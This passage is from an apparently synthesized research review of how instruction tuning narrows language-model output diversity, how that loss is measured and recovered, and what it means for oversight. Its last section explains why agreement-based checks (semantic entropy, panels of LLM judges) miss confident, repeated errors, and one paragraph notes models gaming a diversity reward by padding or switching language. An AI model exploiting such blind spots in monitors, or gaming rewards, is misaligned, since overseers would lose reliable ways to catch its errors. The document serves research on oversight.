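Liu's figure for next-token uncertainty isn't quite comparable with the others, because a model can be unsure which synonym comes next and still always make the same point. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates these two kinds of diversity and reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect them differently. Some of the disagreement about stages therefore comes from using different measures. The difference in measures also partly explains why Guo and colleagues found, in another OLMo model, that DPO rather than SFT narrowed sentence structure.

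In three of the four rows, SFT caused the larger loss of variety. This may overstate its role, because a base model's score can include variety from off-task text, which SFT removes. The comparison between SFT and DPO does not have this problem, because both models follow instructions. Preference tuning clearly removes variety in some pipelines, but it is unlikely to be the main cause in all of them.

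### What SFT does to variety

SFT has a different optimum from RLHF. It trains a model to give high probability to the answers in its data. A model that fitted the data perfectly would produce each kind of answer as often as it appears there, so training on varied answers should lead to varied outputs.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with the probability that two answers to the same prompt match. They divided the model's figure by the figure for people, so a ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another. They also proved a limit on the mismatch:

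|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

C is the probability of a match. SFT reduces the divergence on the right, and as that divergence approaches zero, the difference in variety must also approach zero.

In their survey experiment, they took four small models that had already been tuned and fine-tuned them on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough data, the ratios for all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than people. SFT moved the ratios toward 1 whether they started above or below it.

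Ordinary SFT data usually include only one answer to each prompt, whereas a survey includes hundreds of answers to the same question. If an instruction dataset contains a single poem about autumn, the model has to learn from other prompts how much such poems can vary. If one or two teacher models wrote all the answers, it will probably learn that they vary very little.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned models on AI-written data and found that drawing the data from diverse sources helped preserve the breadth of the output. This agrees with the recovery of variety in Olmo 3 Instruct.

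Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, emphasize the training process as well as the data. Their tests include three models that had only been pretrained, so earlier preference tuning could not explain the results. The range of outputs narrowed after SFT on Alpaca, a common instruction dataset. Klypa and Cherednichenko suggest that SFT on a small dataset neglects its rare patterns and makes the model forget some of what it learned in pretraining.

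To counter both, they changed the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The new loss gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts poorly and keeps it from becoming too confident about the rest. This increased variety while keeping quality high, but it doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because a loss that discourages confidence would probably add variety whatever caused the narrowing.

On reasoning tasks, too, the loss of diversity begins before reinforcement learning. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that SFT makes a model more likely to solve a problem on one attempt, but soon less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse this decline.

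### Is the convergence already in the base model?

Fortier and colleagues accept that the similarity appears at SFT but doubt that SFT creates it. They first measured the similarity among 50 answers to each of the 100 open-ended prompts from the hivemind study, using two sizes each of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. After SFT, the answers to most prompts already had an average similarity above 0.7, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly. The ranking of prompts by answer similarity changed little from stage to stage, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

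They then ran SFT themselves on the Llama 3.1 8B base model, using 950 general examples from a small public dataset and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [something]". None of these metaphors was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons they expected the model to make. The tuned model still developed a favorite comparison for every topic except hope, where its answers were more spread out. Since the added examples taught only the format, the favorites probably came from pretraining.

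Next, they added one metaphor for each test topic. When it used the model's existing favorite comparison, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. When it used the sixth most common comparison, that one reached only 1% to 12%. They also tried implausible metaphors based on food, such as time as a sandwich or nostalgia as a cupcake. The model did not adopt these, and it still usually compared time to a river.

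Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their own follow-up weakens that claim, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times in the data, or about 0.5% to 0.7% of this small dataset. If the share matters, the equivalent in Olmo 3's 2.3 million SFT examples would be roughly 12,000 to 16,000 repetitions. That is a lot for one odd metaphor, but not for a habit that a teacher model shows in thousands of stories. If the raw count matters instead, a handful might be enough.

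The food metaphors are also an extreme case. SFT may fail to teach a model a comparison that makes little sense but easily teach it a sensible word that the base model rarely uses. The latter seems to have happened with "serendipity" in Parikh's tests of OLMo 3.1.

Finally, Fortier and colleagues looked for the same favorites in base models, using three kinds of prompt. A plain opening such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" drew varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. Putting three well-known metaphors before it made the answers much more alike, and beginning the text instead with "Sure! Happy to help." had an even stronger effect. With that phrase at the start, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

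This is the best evidence that a base model can give similar answers without any tuning, but the prompts caused some of the similarity. The three examples in them were clichés, such as life as a journey, which might lead a person to offer a cliché too. When Fortier and colleagues replaced the examples with metaphors about nature, the model's comparisons also shifted toward nature. Less common examples made the answers somewhat less alike.

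The cheerful opening "Happy to help" has a different problem, because it may lead a recent base model to imitate the assistants in its training data. The model's outputs would then converge before tuning, but the cause would be the tuning of earlier models rather than human writing or the task of predicting text.

Tuning also affects which answer a model gives most often. The most common comparison in the Llama base model's outputs was not always the most common after SFT or in Meta's own tuned version. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model could converge on any of several answers, and that prompts or SFT data determine which. In a preliminary check, they found that a comparison's frequency in the pretraining text does not by itself predict which one becomes most common.

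### Weighing the explanations

The three accounts conflict less than their proponents sometimes suggest. Pretraining makes some answers more likely than others, SFT can turn one of these into the usual answer, and preference tuning can multiply that answer's existing advantage. The accounts differ in how much of the homogenization they attribute to each stage.

Dierking and colleagues show that one-sided data can narrow a model under SFT, DPO or RLHF. They trained models toward one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individual choice versus loyalty to a group. With all three methods, the favored side increasingly became the default, even if the model had leaned the other way at the start. Under SFT, models chose it on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. Tuning can therefore overturn an existing lean, which counts against the strongest version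 of the pretraining account. However, the models were choosing between two sensible options, which is easier than learning to give an unlikely answer, such as comparing time to a sandwich.

On current evidence, the content of the SFT data looks like the largest single influence on variety in the Olmo 3 models. The same base model lost very different amounts of variety when trained on different data, and broader data restored some of it. Preference tuning matters most when the model's outputs are still varied after SFT. Pretraining seems to explain which answers become most common better than it explains how dominant they become. These conclusions are not secure for commercial models, because their developers don't release the checkpoints needed to test them.

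No published comparison has varied all three causes while holding the rest fixed. Such an experiment could start from two base models, a recent one and one trained only on text from before chatbots, such as Pythia. Each would undergo SFT twice on the same prompts, once with answers from one model and once with answers from many people. Each of the four resulting checkpoints would then undergo DPO separately on ordinary preference pairs, the same pairs with random labels, and pairs whose two answers have equal probability under the base model. This would produce 12 final models to compare with the four SFT checkpoints.

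| Comparison | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| SFT answers from one model or from many people | If many writers prevent most of the loss, the SFT data are the main cause |
| Real or random preference labels | If random labels narrow the answers as much, the optimization is responsible and raters' tastes are not |
| Ordinary pairs or pairs matched for familiarity | If matching reduces the loss, typicality bias is part of the cause |
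| Older or recent base model | If both converge on the same answers, the habit probably comes from human text; if only the recent one does, AI-written text is the likelier source |

Typicality bias also predicts more specifically that, among equally good short answers such as names of trees, tuning raises the probabilities to a power. This multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between any two answers' probabilities by the same number. If the power is 3, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 8 times as likely, and one that was 3 times as likely becomes 27 times as likely. Researchers could check this by comparing the ratios in existing checkpoints from before and after DPO. If they don't follow a pattern like this, something other than a general preference for familiar answers is determining which answers remain likely.

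## Testing whether variety was lost, hidden or only errors removed

Suppose someone asks a base model sixteen times how to fall asleep faster. Five answers each give different good advice, such as keeping a regular bedtime or avoiding coffee, and the other eleven turn into advertisements or contradict themselves. The tuned model recommends a regular bedtime all sixteen times. Any measure of variety will show a large drop, but most of the answers that disappeared were bad.

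The four other good suggestions may be hidden, meaning the tuned model can still give them but doesn't by default, or they may be lost, meaning it fails to give them even when asked. All three changes can happen together, and each needs its own test.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors removed | Measure variety among good answers only | The base and tuned models differ little |
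| Alternatives hidden | Ask for several answers, or for unusual ones | Good alternatives appear |
| Alternatives lost | Describe a particular alternative and ask for it | The model still gives its usual answer |

The test for loss cannot prove that an alternative is gone, because a different prompt wording might have produced it. It can only show that the alternative has become harder to reach.

### Several answers gathered into one

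Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that tuning removes little of value. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 yes-or-no questions about disputed subjects and 50 open-ended requests, with five answers to each. On the disputed questions, the average vocabulary overlap between answers rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model. The chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long.

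To find out what information the chat model left out, researchers had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of its information the chat model's answer covered. The chat model's answer usually covered the helpful base-model answers, and those containing information it left out tended to be unhelpful.

The base model mostly answered the disputed questions with yes or no. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and did so more consistently from one sample to the next. In Lake and colleagues' terms, tuning reduced distributional pluralism (variety across answers) and increased Overton pluralism (the range of views within a single answer).

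This explanation is convincing for questions that ask for information. Someone who wants to know the arguments about a disputed subject is better off with one answer that covers them all than with five answers that each give one. The explanation doesn't apply to fiction, because nobody can merge five stories into one longer story that replaces them all.

Even for factual questions, merging may not fully explain the overlap. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the disputed questions were less than a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's, so they had less room for several views. Yet they overlapped even more, at 0.45. GPT-4 is also a tuned model and may rate assistant-like answers as more helpful than a person would.

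### Variety among good answers

Shypula and colleagues measure "effective semantic diversity", which counts only variety among outputs that are good enough. Their 108 programming tasks describe a program's input but leave open what the program should do with it. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same outputs for all of those inputs.

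The simplest version of the score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts. Suppose a base model makes 16 attempts and produces 4 valid programs, each doing something different. The tuned model also makes 16 attempts and produces 14 valid programs, which do 7 different things. The tuned model scores 0.44 and the base model 0.25, although all of the base model's valid programs are distinct and only half of the tuned model's are.

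In the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, preference-tuned models had more effective diversity than base or SFT models, but less variety among their valid programs alone. Tuning had therefore both removed errors and reduced variety among the programs that worked. Someone who can generate many programs and discard the broken ones still does better with the tuned model.

The result depends partly on the scoring rules. As the paper defines it, a second version of the score compares programs in pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as different. If eight of sixteen programs fail and the other eight are identical, 64 of the 120 pairs count as different, for a score of 0.53. If all sixteen work and are identical, the score is 0. This version therefore inflates the scores of models whose programs work about half the time.

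For stories, a judge model rates quality and similarity from 0 to 1, and the score for a pair is

quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity)

If a base model's stories have a quality score of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.3, a pair scores 0.175 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7). Tuned stories with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.7 score 0.243, so the tuned model wins even though its stories are much less varied. If the judge had given the base stories 0.6 for quality, they would have scored 0.252 and won. The ranking for creative writing therefore depends on how far apart a judge model sets its quality scores.

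Karouzos and colleagues used a more direct method, leaving out wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured how much variety of meaning fell between the Olmo 3 base model and its tuned versions, first among all answers and then among correct ones. For example, if variety falls by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among correct ones, 60% of the fall remains among correct answers, and removing errors accounts for the rest.

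| Task | Share of the fall that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83.4% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 57% to 64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | Under 10% |

The IFEval figure probably overstates the loss of good answers. An answer passes if it meets a requirement such as a minimum length, which a rambling answer can do as easily as a useful one. Some of the persisting 83.4% may therefore be bad text that tuning removed.

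The figures for code may err in the other direction, because embeddings can miss differences in how programs work. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs, which varied much less for the Think model (0.53) than for the base model (0.89). But the 0.53 comes from HumanEval and the 0.89 from MBPP, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The missing variety had some use even in maths, where sampling 16 answers and taking the most common one can improve accuracy. Karouzos and colleagues compared the effect of this voting method on two models that each got about 49% of algebra problems right on one attempt. Voting raised accuracy by 15 points for the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, but by only 7 points for the Think model run without its reasoning. The first model had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Part of the difference in improvement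 may also come from the wrong answers, since voting works best when errors are scattered.

Correct answers can also differ in quality. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that narrowing sometimes improves performance, for example because models write efficient code more often. Losing solutions that were correct but slow would matter to few people.

### Asking for several answers at once

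The simplest way to test for hidden alternatives is to ask for them. Zhang and colleagues, who attribute the narrowing to raters' preference for familiar text, propose a prompt called Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks the model for five responses with a probability for each. The user can also require every probability to be below 0.10, which pushes the model toward rarer answers. They reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any prompt, and that the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a range, rather than the one familiar joke the model would give if asked for a single joke.

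In creative writing, the Verbalized Sampling prompt produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety of meaning as a direct request. After DPO, Tülu 3 kept about 67% of the base model's variety in poems when prompted with Verbalized Sampling, but only 24% when asked directly. The standard Verbalized Sampling prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models, which also gained more variety from it.

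People noticed the difference too. Zhang and colleagues had them rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Several in a list | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list, not from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that Verbalized Sampling did no better than a plain request for a full list. On simple questions with many right answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Moving the plain request to the system prompt, where Verbalized Sampling puts its instructions, lowered its coverage to 76%, so the position of the instructions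 seems to matter more here than the probabilities.

Asking for lists also inflates a method's diversity score. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers per prompt in six lists of five. If a model returned the same five different answers in every list, 360 of the 435 possible pairs, or 83%, would still differ. A high score shows that the model can give several different answers at once, but not that it will give new ones when asked again.

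Still, the alternatives appeared without retraining, so at least some of them were only hidden. How much variety can be recovered this way depends on the task. In tests on book reviews and code, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to the prompt or the sampling settings were not enough to undo the narrowing.

### Describing a range without producing it

A model may be able to list the alternatives and still give the same one whenever someone asks for a single answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested this by telling GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls.

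The study measures error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the intended and actual shares. In this example, it is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. Across five such targets, the average error was 0.52 with plain instructions. The lowest average with seven other prompting methods, including step-by-step reasoning, was 0.43. When GPT-4o described the whole distribution in one call, the error was 0.03.

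The prompts behind that last figure stated the targets, so the model only had to repeat them. A test with 100 opinion-survey questions is more informative because GPT-4o had to supply the distribution itself. Its average error was 0.22 when it directly estimated how Americans had answered, and 0.46 when it answered the questions one at a time in the role of 100 different Americans.

Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some targets, the odds in favor of the top answer were more than e¹⁴ to 1, or about a million to one. Turning those odds into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's limit is 2. The other answer still has some probability, but too little to turn up in practice.

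Tuning makes the problem worse but isn't its only source. The average error rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.34 in the tuned one for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5 7B. All three base models also did badly on the two targets with five unequal options. The Qwen base model's error was 0.17 after further pretraining, mainly on code, so extra training alone doesn't raise the error.

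One person collecting ideas can get variety by asking the model for a list. This doesn't help a thousand people who each ask for one idea, because every conversation starts fresh and the model produces the same idea each time. A developer could have software request a list behind the scenes and pick one item at random, but then the variety comes from the software.

### Random numbers, hiding places and poems

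In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions on tasks that reward unpredictability. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. The tuned models strongly favored 7, which was also the base models' most common answer, but by a much smaller margin.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the tuned models used the numbers far more evenly, but they tended to avoid repeats, while random sequences of this length most often contain three repeats. As with Verbalized Sampling, the tuned models varied their answers when they could see the earlier ones.

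Avoiding repeats doesn't help against an opponent who can predict the next choice. In a game of hide-and-seek, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and always searched the place the model was most likely to choose. A player who hid at random would win 71 percentage points more rounds than it lost. The 70-billion-parameter base model finished 51 points ahead, the SFT version 6 points ahead, and the other three tuned versions 30 to 38 points behind. The tuned models were predictable even though the prompt showed them their choices in earlier rounds.

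West and Potts also had people compare short poems written by the base model and two of the tuned models on four subjects. People judged the base model's poem the most original on every subject, which had about a 1 in 81 chance of happening if the three models were equally good. They judged a tuned model's poem the most pleasant every time. When they chose the poem they preferred, the base model won once, and its poems usually ranked low. Preference had a modest correlation with pleasantness (0.34) and almost none with originality (−0.08).

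The test is small, with only five poems per model on each subject, and readers may call a poem original because it is odd. But it does suggest why training on preferences could make a model somewhat less original even if no rater dislikes originality itself.

### When instructions stop working

The strongest evidence that tuning can put answers out of reach comes from Dierking and colleagues, who trained models toward one side of disagreements about cultural values. Each question described an everyday decision and offered two reasonable actions, one for each side. The researchers excluded all questions about work and family from the training data to test whether the effects spread to new topics.

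At intervals during training, researchers described one side of a question to the model and told it to answer accordingly. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching action for each side. The models were highly steerable at the start but became less so as training went on, including on questions about work and family. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model made steerability fall further under both RLHF and DPO.

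A model might fail because it can't tell which action fits the requested side, or because it can tell but chooses the other action. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues used nearly the same prompt to ask the model which action expressed the described side. On most questions where steering failed, the model also got this question wrong. On a smaller number, it recognized the right action but still didn't choose it.

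A model that fails to recognize the other side may still have the knowledge to do so. The final Llama 3.1 checkpoints recognized both sides on almost none of the questions, whereas guessing would get both right about a quarter of the time. A score that low suggests that the model was picking the trained side's action whatever the question was. It could have this habit and still be able to tell the two sides apart.

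Two other results support this reading. When the models answered in their own words, steerability declined later, and some checkpoints that no longer chose the other side's action could still argue for it. Dierking and colleagues also briefly trained the final Llama checkpoints on recognition questions. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on questions outside the training data, while the default answers mostly stayed with the trained side. They acknowledge that the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks.

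Ordinary instructions therefore could not recover the other side's answers, but the training had probably not erased them. Because the training was deliberately one-sided, the experiment can't show how much steerability commercial models have lost. However, the tuned Llama 3.1 405B could not continue some texts in their original style even when told to, which suggests that ordinary tuning can cause a similar problem with style.

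### Training for variety

If prompts recover only part of the variety, developers can try to keep it during training, for example by rewarding answers for being different as well as good. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called Darling that does this. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier decides which of them mean the same thing. Each answer's quality reward is then multiplied by the share of the other seven that differ from it. A joke that three other answers repeat gets 4/7 of its quality reward, while a unique joke gets all of it, which is still little if the joke is terrible.

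The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was already a tuned model.

| Version | Average number of distinct answers | Win rate on a test of answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Reinforcement learning for quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% |

Training for quality alone removed about 60% of the distinct answers, so this loss is not an unavoidable result of improving answers. Darling does require a classifier trained on human judgements of which answers are equivalent. It may also have side effects. When asked for a single wallet shop and no explanation, Llama 3.3 70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with Darling, it named three different shops in four answers, but explained each choice at length despite the instruction.

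A model can also cheat a reward for being different by switching language or padding its answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) penalizes both and gives the diversity reward only to answers above a quality threshold. It also makes the variety optional. During training, the prompt assigns the model a numbered role, and the model earns a reward when its answers in one role differ from those in the others. Without a role, the model is meant to behave as usual, which suits questions with one right answer. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B named 18 shades before training and 40 after training, when it used its roles. *PRISM* (2026) also makes variety available on request, and reports that this preserves variety during later reinforcement learning on maths and code.

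For contested questions, a developer may care less about the amount of variety than about how often each view appears. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty to RLHF for departing from a chosen mixture of views. In the best solution, the share of view s is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the penalty. If ordinary RLHF would give one view 99% of the time and the target is an even split, α = 0.5 lowers that share to 91% and α = 0.9 lowers it to 61%. The penalty changes only how often each view appears, and leaves the choice among answers expressing the same view as it was. In two preliminary tests, a practical version moved the mixture closer to the target while training still raised the reward on a different value. Somebody has to choose the target, though, and for a disputed question that choice is itself disputed.

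Fine-tuning on people's answers avoids choosing a number, because the data supply the target. Skobelev and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models moved toward the human level of variety on surveys and code, also explain why a model can start out too varied. They split the difference between the model's chance of repeating an answer and people's chance, averaged over training runs, into three parts:

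variance + squared bias + 2 × (human shares · bias)

The variance is how much the model's probabilities change between training runs, and the bias is how far their average is from the human shares. These two parts can only increase repetition. The last part is the sum of each answer's human share times its bias, so it is negative when the model gives too little probability to people's common answers.

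Suppose people name oak 60% of the time, willow 30% and pine 10%, while a model reliably names each a third of the time. Two people give the same answer 46% of the time, and two of the model's answers match 33% of the time. The variance is zero, the squared bias adds 0.13 and the last part subtracts 0.25, which gives the difference of −0.13 after rounding. This model is more varied than people, and a reward for diversity would not correct that.

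Some of the models' excess variety on the programming problems may have been mistakes, because the human programs were all accepted solutions while the models' programs only had to be readable as code. Comparing only correct programs would show how much of the excess was due to mistakes.

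## What similar outputs mean for overseeing AI systems

Several ways of overseeing AI systems treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right. An overseer may put the same question to one model ten times, or use several models to judge the same answer. These methods work only if mistakes tend to produce disagreement, and disagreement is less likely when outputs have become alike.

### Repeated answers as a warning sign

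Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state false things fluently. Semantic entropy is a way to catch these errors without an answer key. As *HalluScan* (2026) describes it, a program samples several answers to a question, groups those that imply each other, and calculates the Shannon index of the groups. If someone asks a model ten times when the old bridge opened, and four answers give 1871, three give 1874 and three give 1902, the score is 1.09, a sign that the model may be guessing. If all ten give 1871, the score is 0, even if 1871 is wrong.

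Liu tested a tuned model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The model answered 790 questions ten times each, and for 40% of the questions all ten answers fell into one group. A check based on disagreement gives all of these questions the same score, so it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a right one, is necessarily 0.500, the same as guessing. Token entropy, the model's uncertainty about each next token, did somewhat better on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.603. It requires only one answer per question, but also the model's token probabilities.

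The 40% figure depends heavily on how answers are grouped. Liu's main method merged answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. Grouping by embeddings put all the answers in a single group for 79% of questions. On a subset of 200 questions, the standard method, which groups answers that imply each other, produced a single group for only 6% to 9%. Semantic entropy based on those standard groups still had an AUROC of only about 0.51, so complete repetition can't be the main reason the check failed on that subset. The answers usually varied, but apparently about as much when they were right as when they were wrong.

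Short answers also raise the single-group rate. Liu's main tests allowed 40 tokens per answer. In a smaller test on 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens lowered the rate from 32% to 8%.

The effect of tuning differed greatly between model families. On the 200 questions, the rate was 1.0% for the base Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the tuned version. It was 5.5% for the tuned Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% for the tuned Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tülu 3. More variety isn't automatically better for this purpose, though. The Qwen base model's ten answers fell into 9.3 groups on average, so a check that flagged disagreement would have flagged nearly every question.

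Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested whether the check works better before tuning. They compared five pairs of base and tuned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 trivia questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones. The tuned models also made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base versions, where a confident error is a wrong answer whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. For 68% of the tuned models' confident errors, ten more samples all gave the same wrong answer.

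Those multiples overstate how much less trustworthy confident answers became, because the tuned models also gave many more confident answers that were right. The deterioration is still large. By the paper's counts, about 3% to 4% of the base models' confident answers were wrong, compared with 11% to 26% of the tuned models'.

Other studies, which did not compare tuned models with base models, also found errors that comparing repeated samples would miss. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of a tuned Llama model's hallucinations on a reading test were identical across ten samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time.

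Developers could try to fix this in training. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* proposes teaching models to vary their answers when they are uncertain. Huang and colleagues instead limited how far DPO could push the preferred answer above the rejected one. Their method led to 35% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO after eight passes through the data, but only 2% fewer after one pass.

### Why agreement among judges is weak evidence

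Developers often use language models as judges, to choose training data or score other models, and may take a vote among several. Suppose three judges classify answers as safe or unsafe, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is right 98% of the time. Now suppose all three produce the same reasoning and verdict on a random half of the cases, and that verdict is still right 80% of the time. A unanimous verdict is then right only 86% of the time, even though each judge is as accurate as before.

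The design effect, which corrects for repeated answers to one prompt, also gives a panel's number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the example ρ is 0.5, so three judges give 1.5 effective votes. Adding more judges can't raise the number of effective votes above 1/ρ, which here is 2. This number measures how much independent information the votes contain, but does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

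Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of all items, about the same as its best member at 71.8%. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, but ambiguity doesn't explain all of the overlap in the models' errors, because the models' votes were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators on the same items.

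Two other studies used the same formula. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to 21 combinations of model and prompt that judged product labels. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers. The judges included five small open-weight models, each with two prompts, and a cross-company panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
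|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three companies' leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

A panel of judges can still be useful when their errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE*, the panel outperformed every individual judge. The judges' errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a judge from another family would usually improve the panel more than adding another prompt.

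The high correlation among the leading models may partly reflect mistakes in the answer key. These judges were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, so even a few wrong labels could account for a large share of their apparent errors, and good judges would be marked wrong on the same pairs. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently made mistakes on 5% of the pairs, the measured correlation would be 0.33, even though the judges' real errors were uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had little effect for the small open-weight models, but those models make far more mistakes of their own.

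They also tested whether preference tuning causes the correlation. After they trained three small models with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This is evidence against the idea that such training always makes judges err together. It doesn't show what tuning does to a base model, because all three models had already been instruction-tuned.

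### Are tuned models' mistakes more alike?

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the four wrong options, they will give the same answer 65% of the time. If they agree 79% of the time, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their final choices.

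Goel and colleagues had nine tuned models judge 39 other models' answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model answered 51% correctly and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

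A judge model can favor a similar model without recognizing it or preferring its style. If both give the same wrong answer to a question, the judge will mark it correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) showed this by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for grading other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

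Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people taking the same exam would also share many mistakes.

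Both studies find that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also split 130 models into base and tuned groups and found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among the tuned models. They suggest this may be because developers used similar instruction data. This is the most direct evidence here that tuning makes models' errors more alike, but it compares groups of models rather than each base model with its own tuned version.

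CAPA can also rise just because models become more confident. Suppose two models always choose the same answer from five options, are right 70% of the time, and give their choice a probability of 60% and each other option 10%. Their CAPA is 0.17. If tuning raises the probability of their choice to 96%, with 1% for each other option, CAPA rises to 0.85, although neither model's answers have changed. Since tuning tends to make models more confident, this could explain some of the steeper trend. Repeating the split with Kim and colleagues' measure, which uses only the chosen options, would show whether it does.

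### Shared errors and shared style

Correlated errors and the uniform AI style are not evidence of each other. Kim and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers, which leave no room for style, and still found that models made the same mistakes. Two assistants can also both open with a polite sentence and give three bulleted reasons, while one concludes that a bridge is safe and the other that it isn't. An oversight panel made up of those two would still be quite useful.

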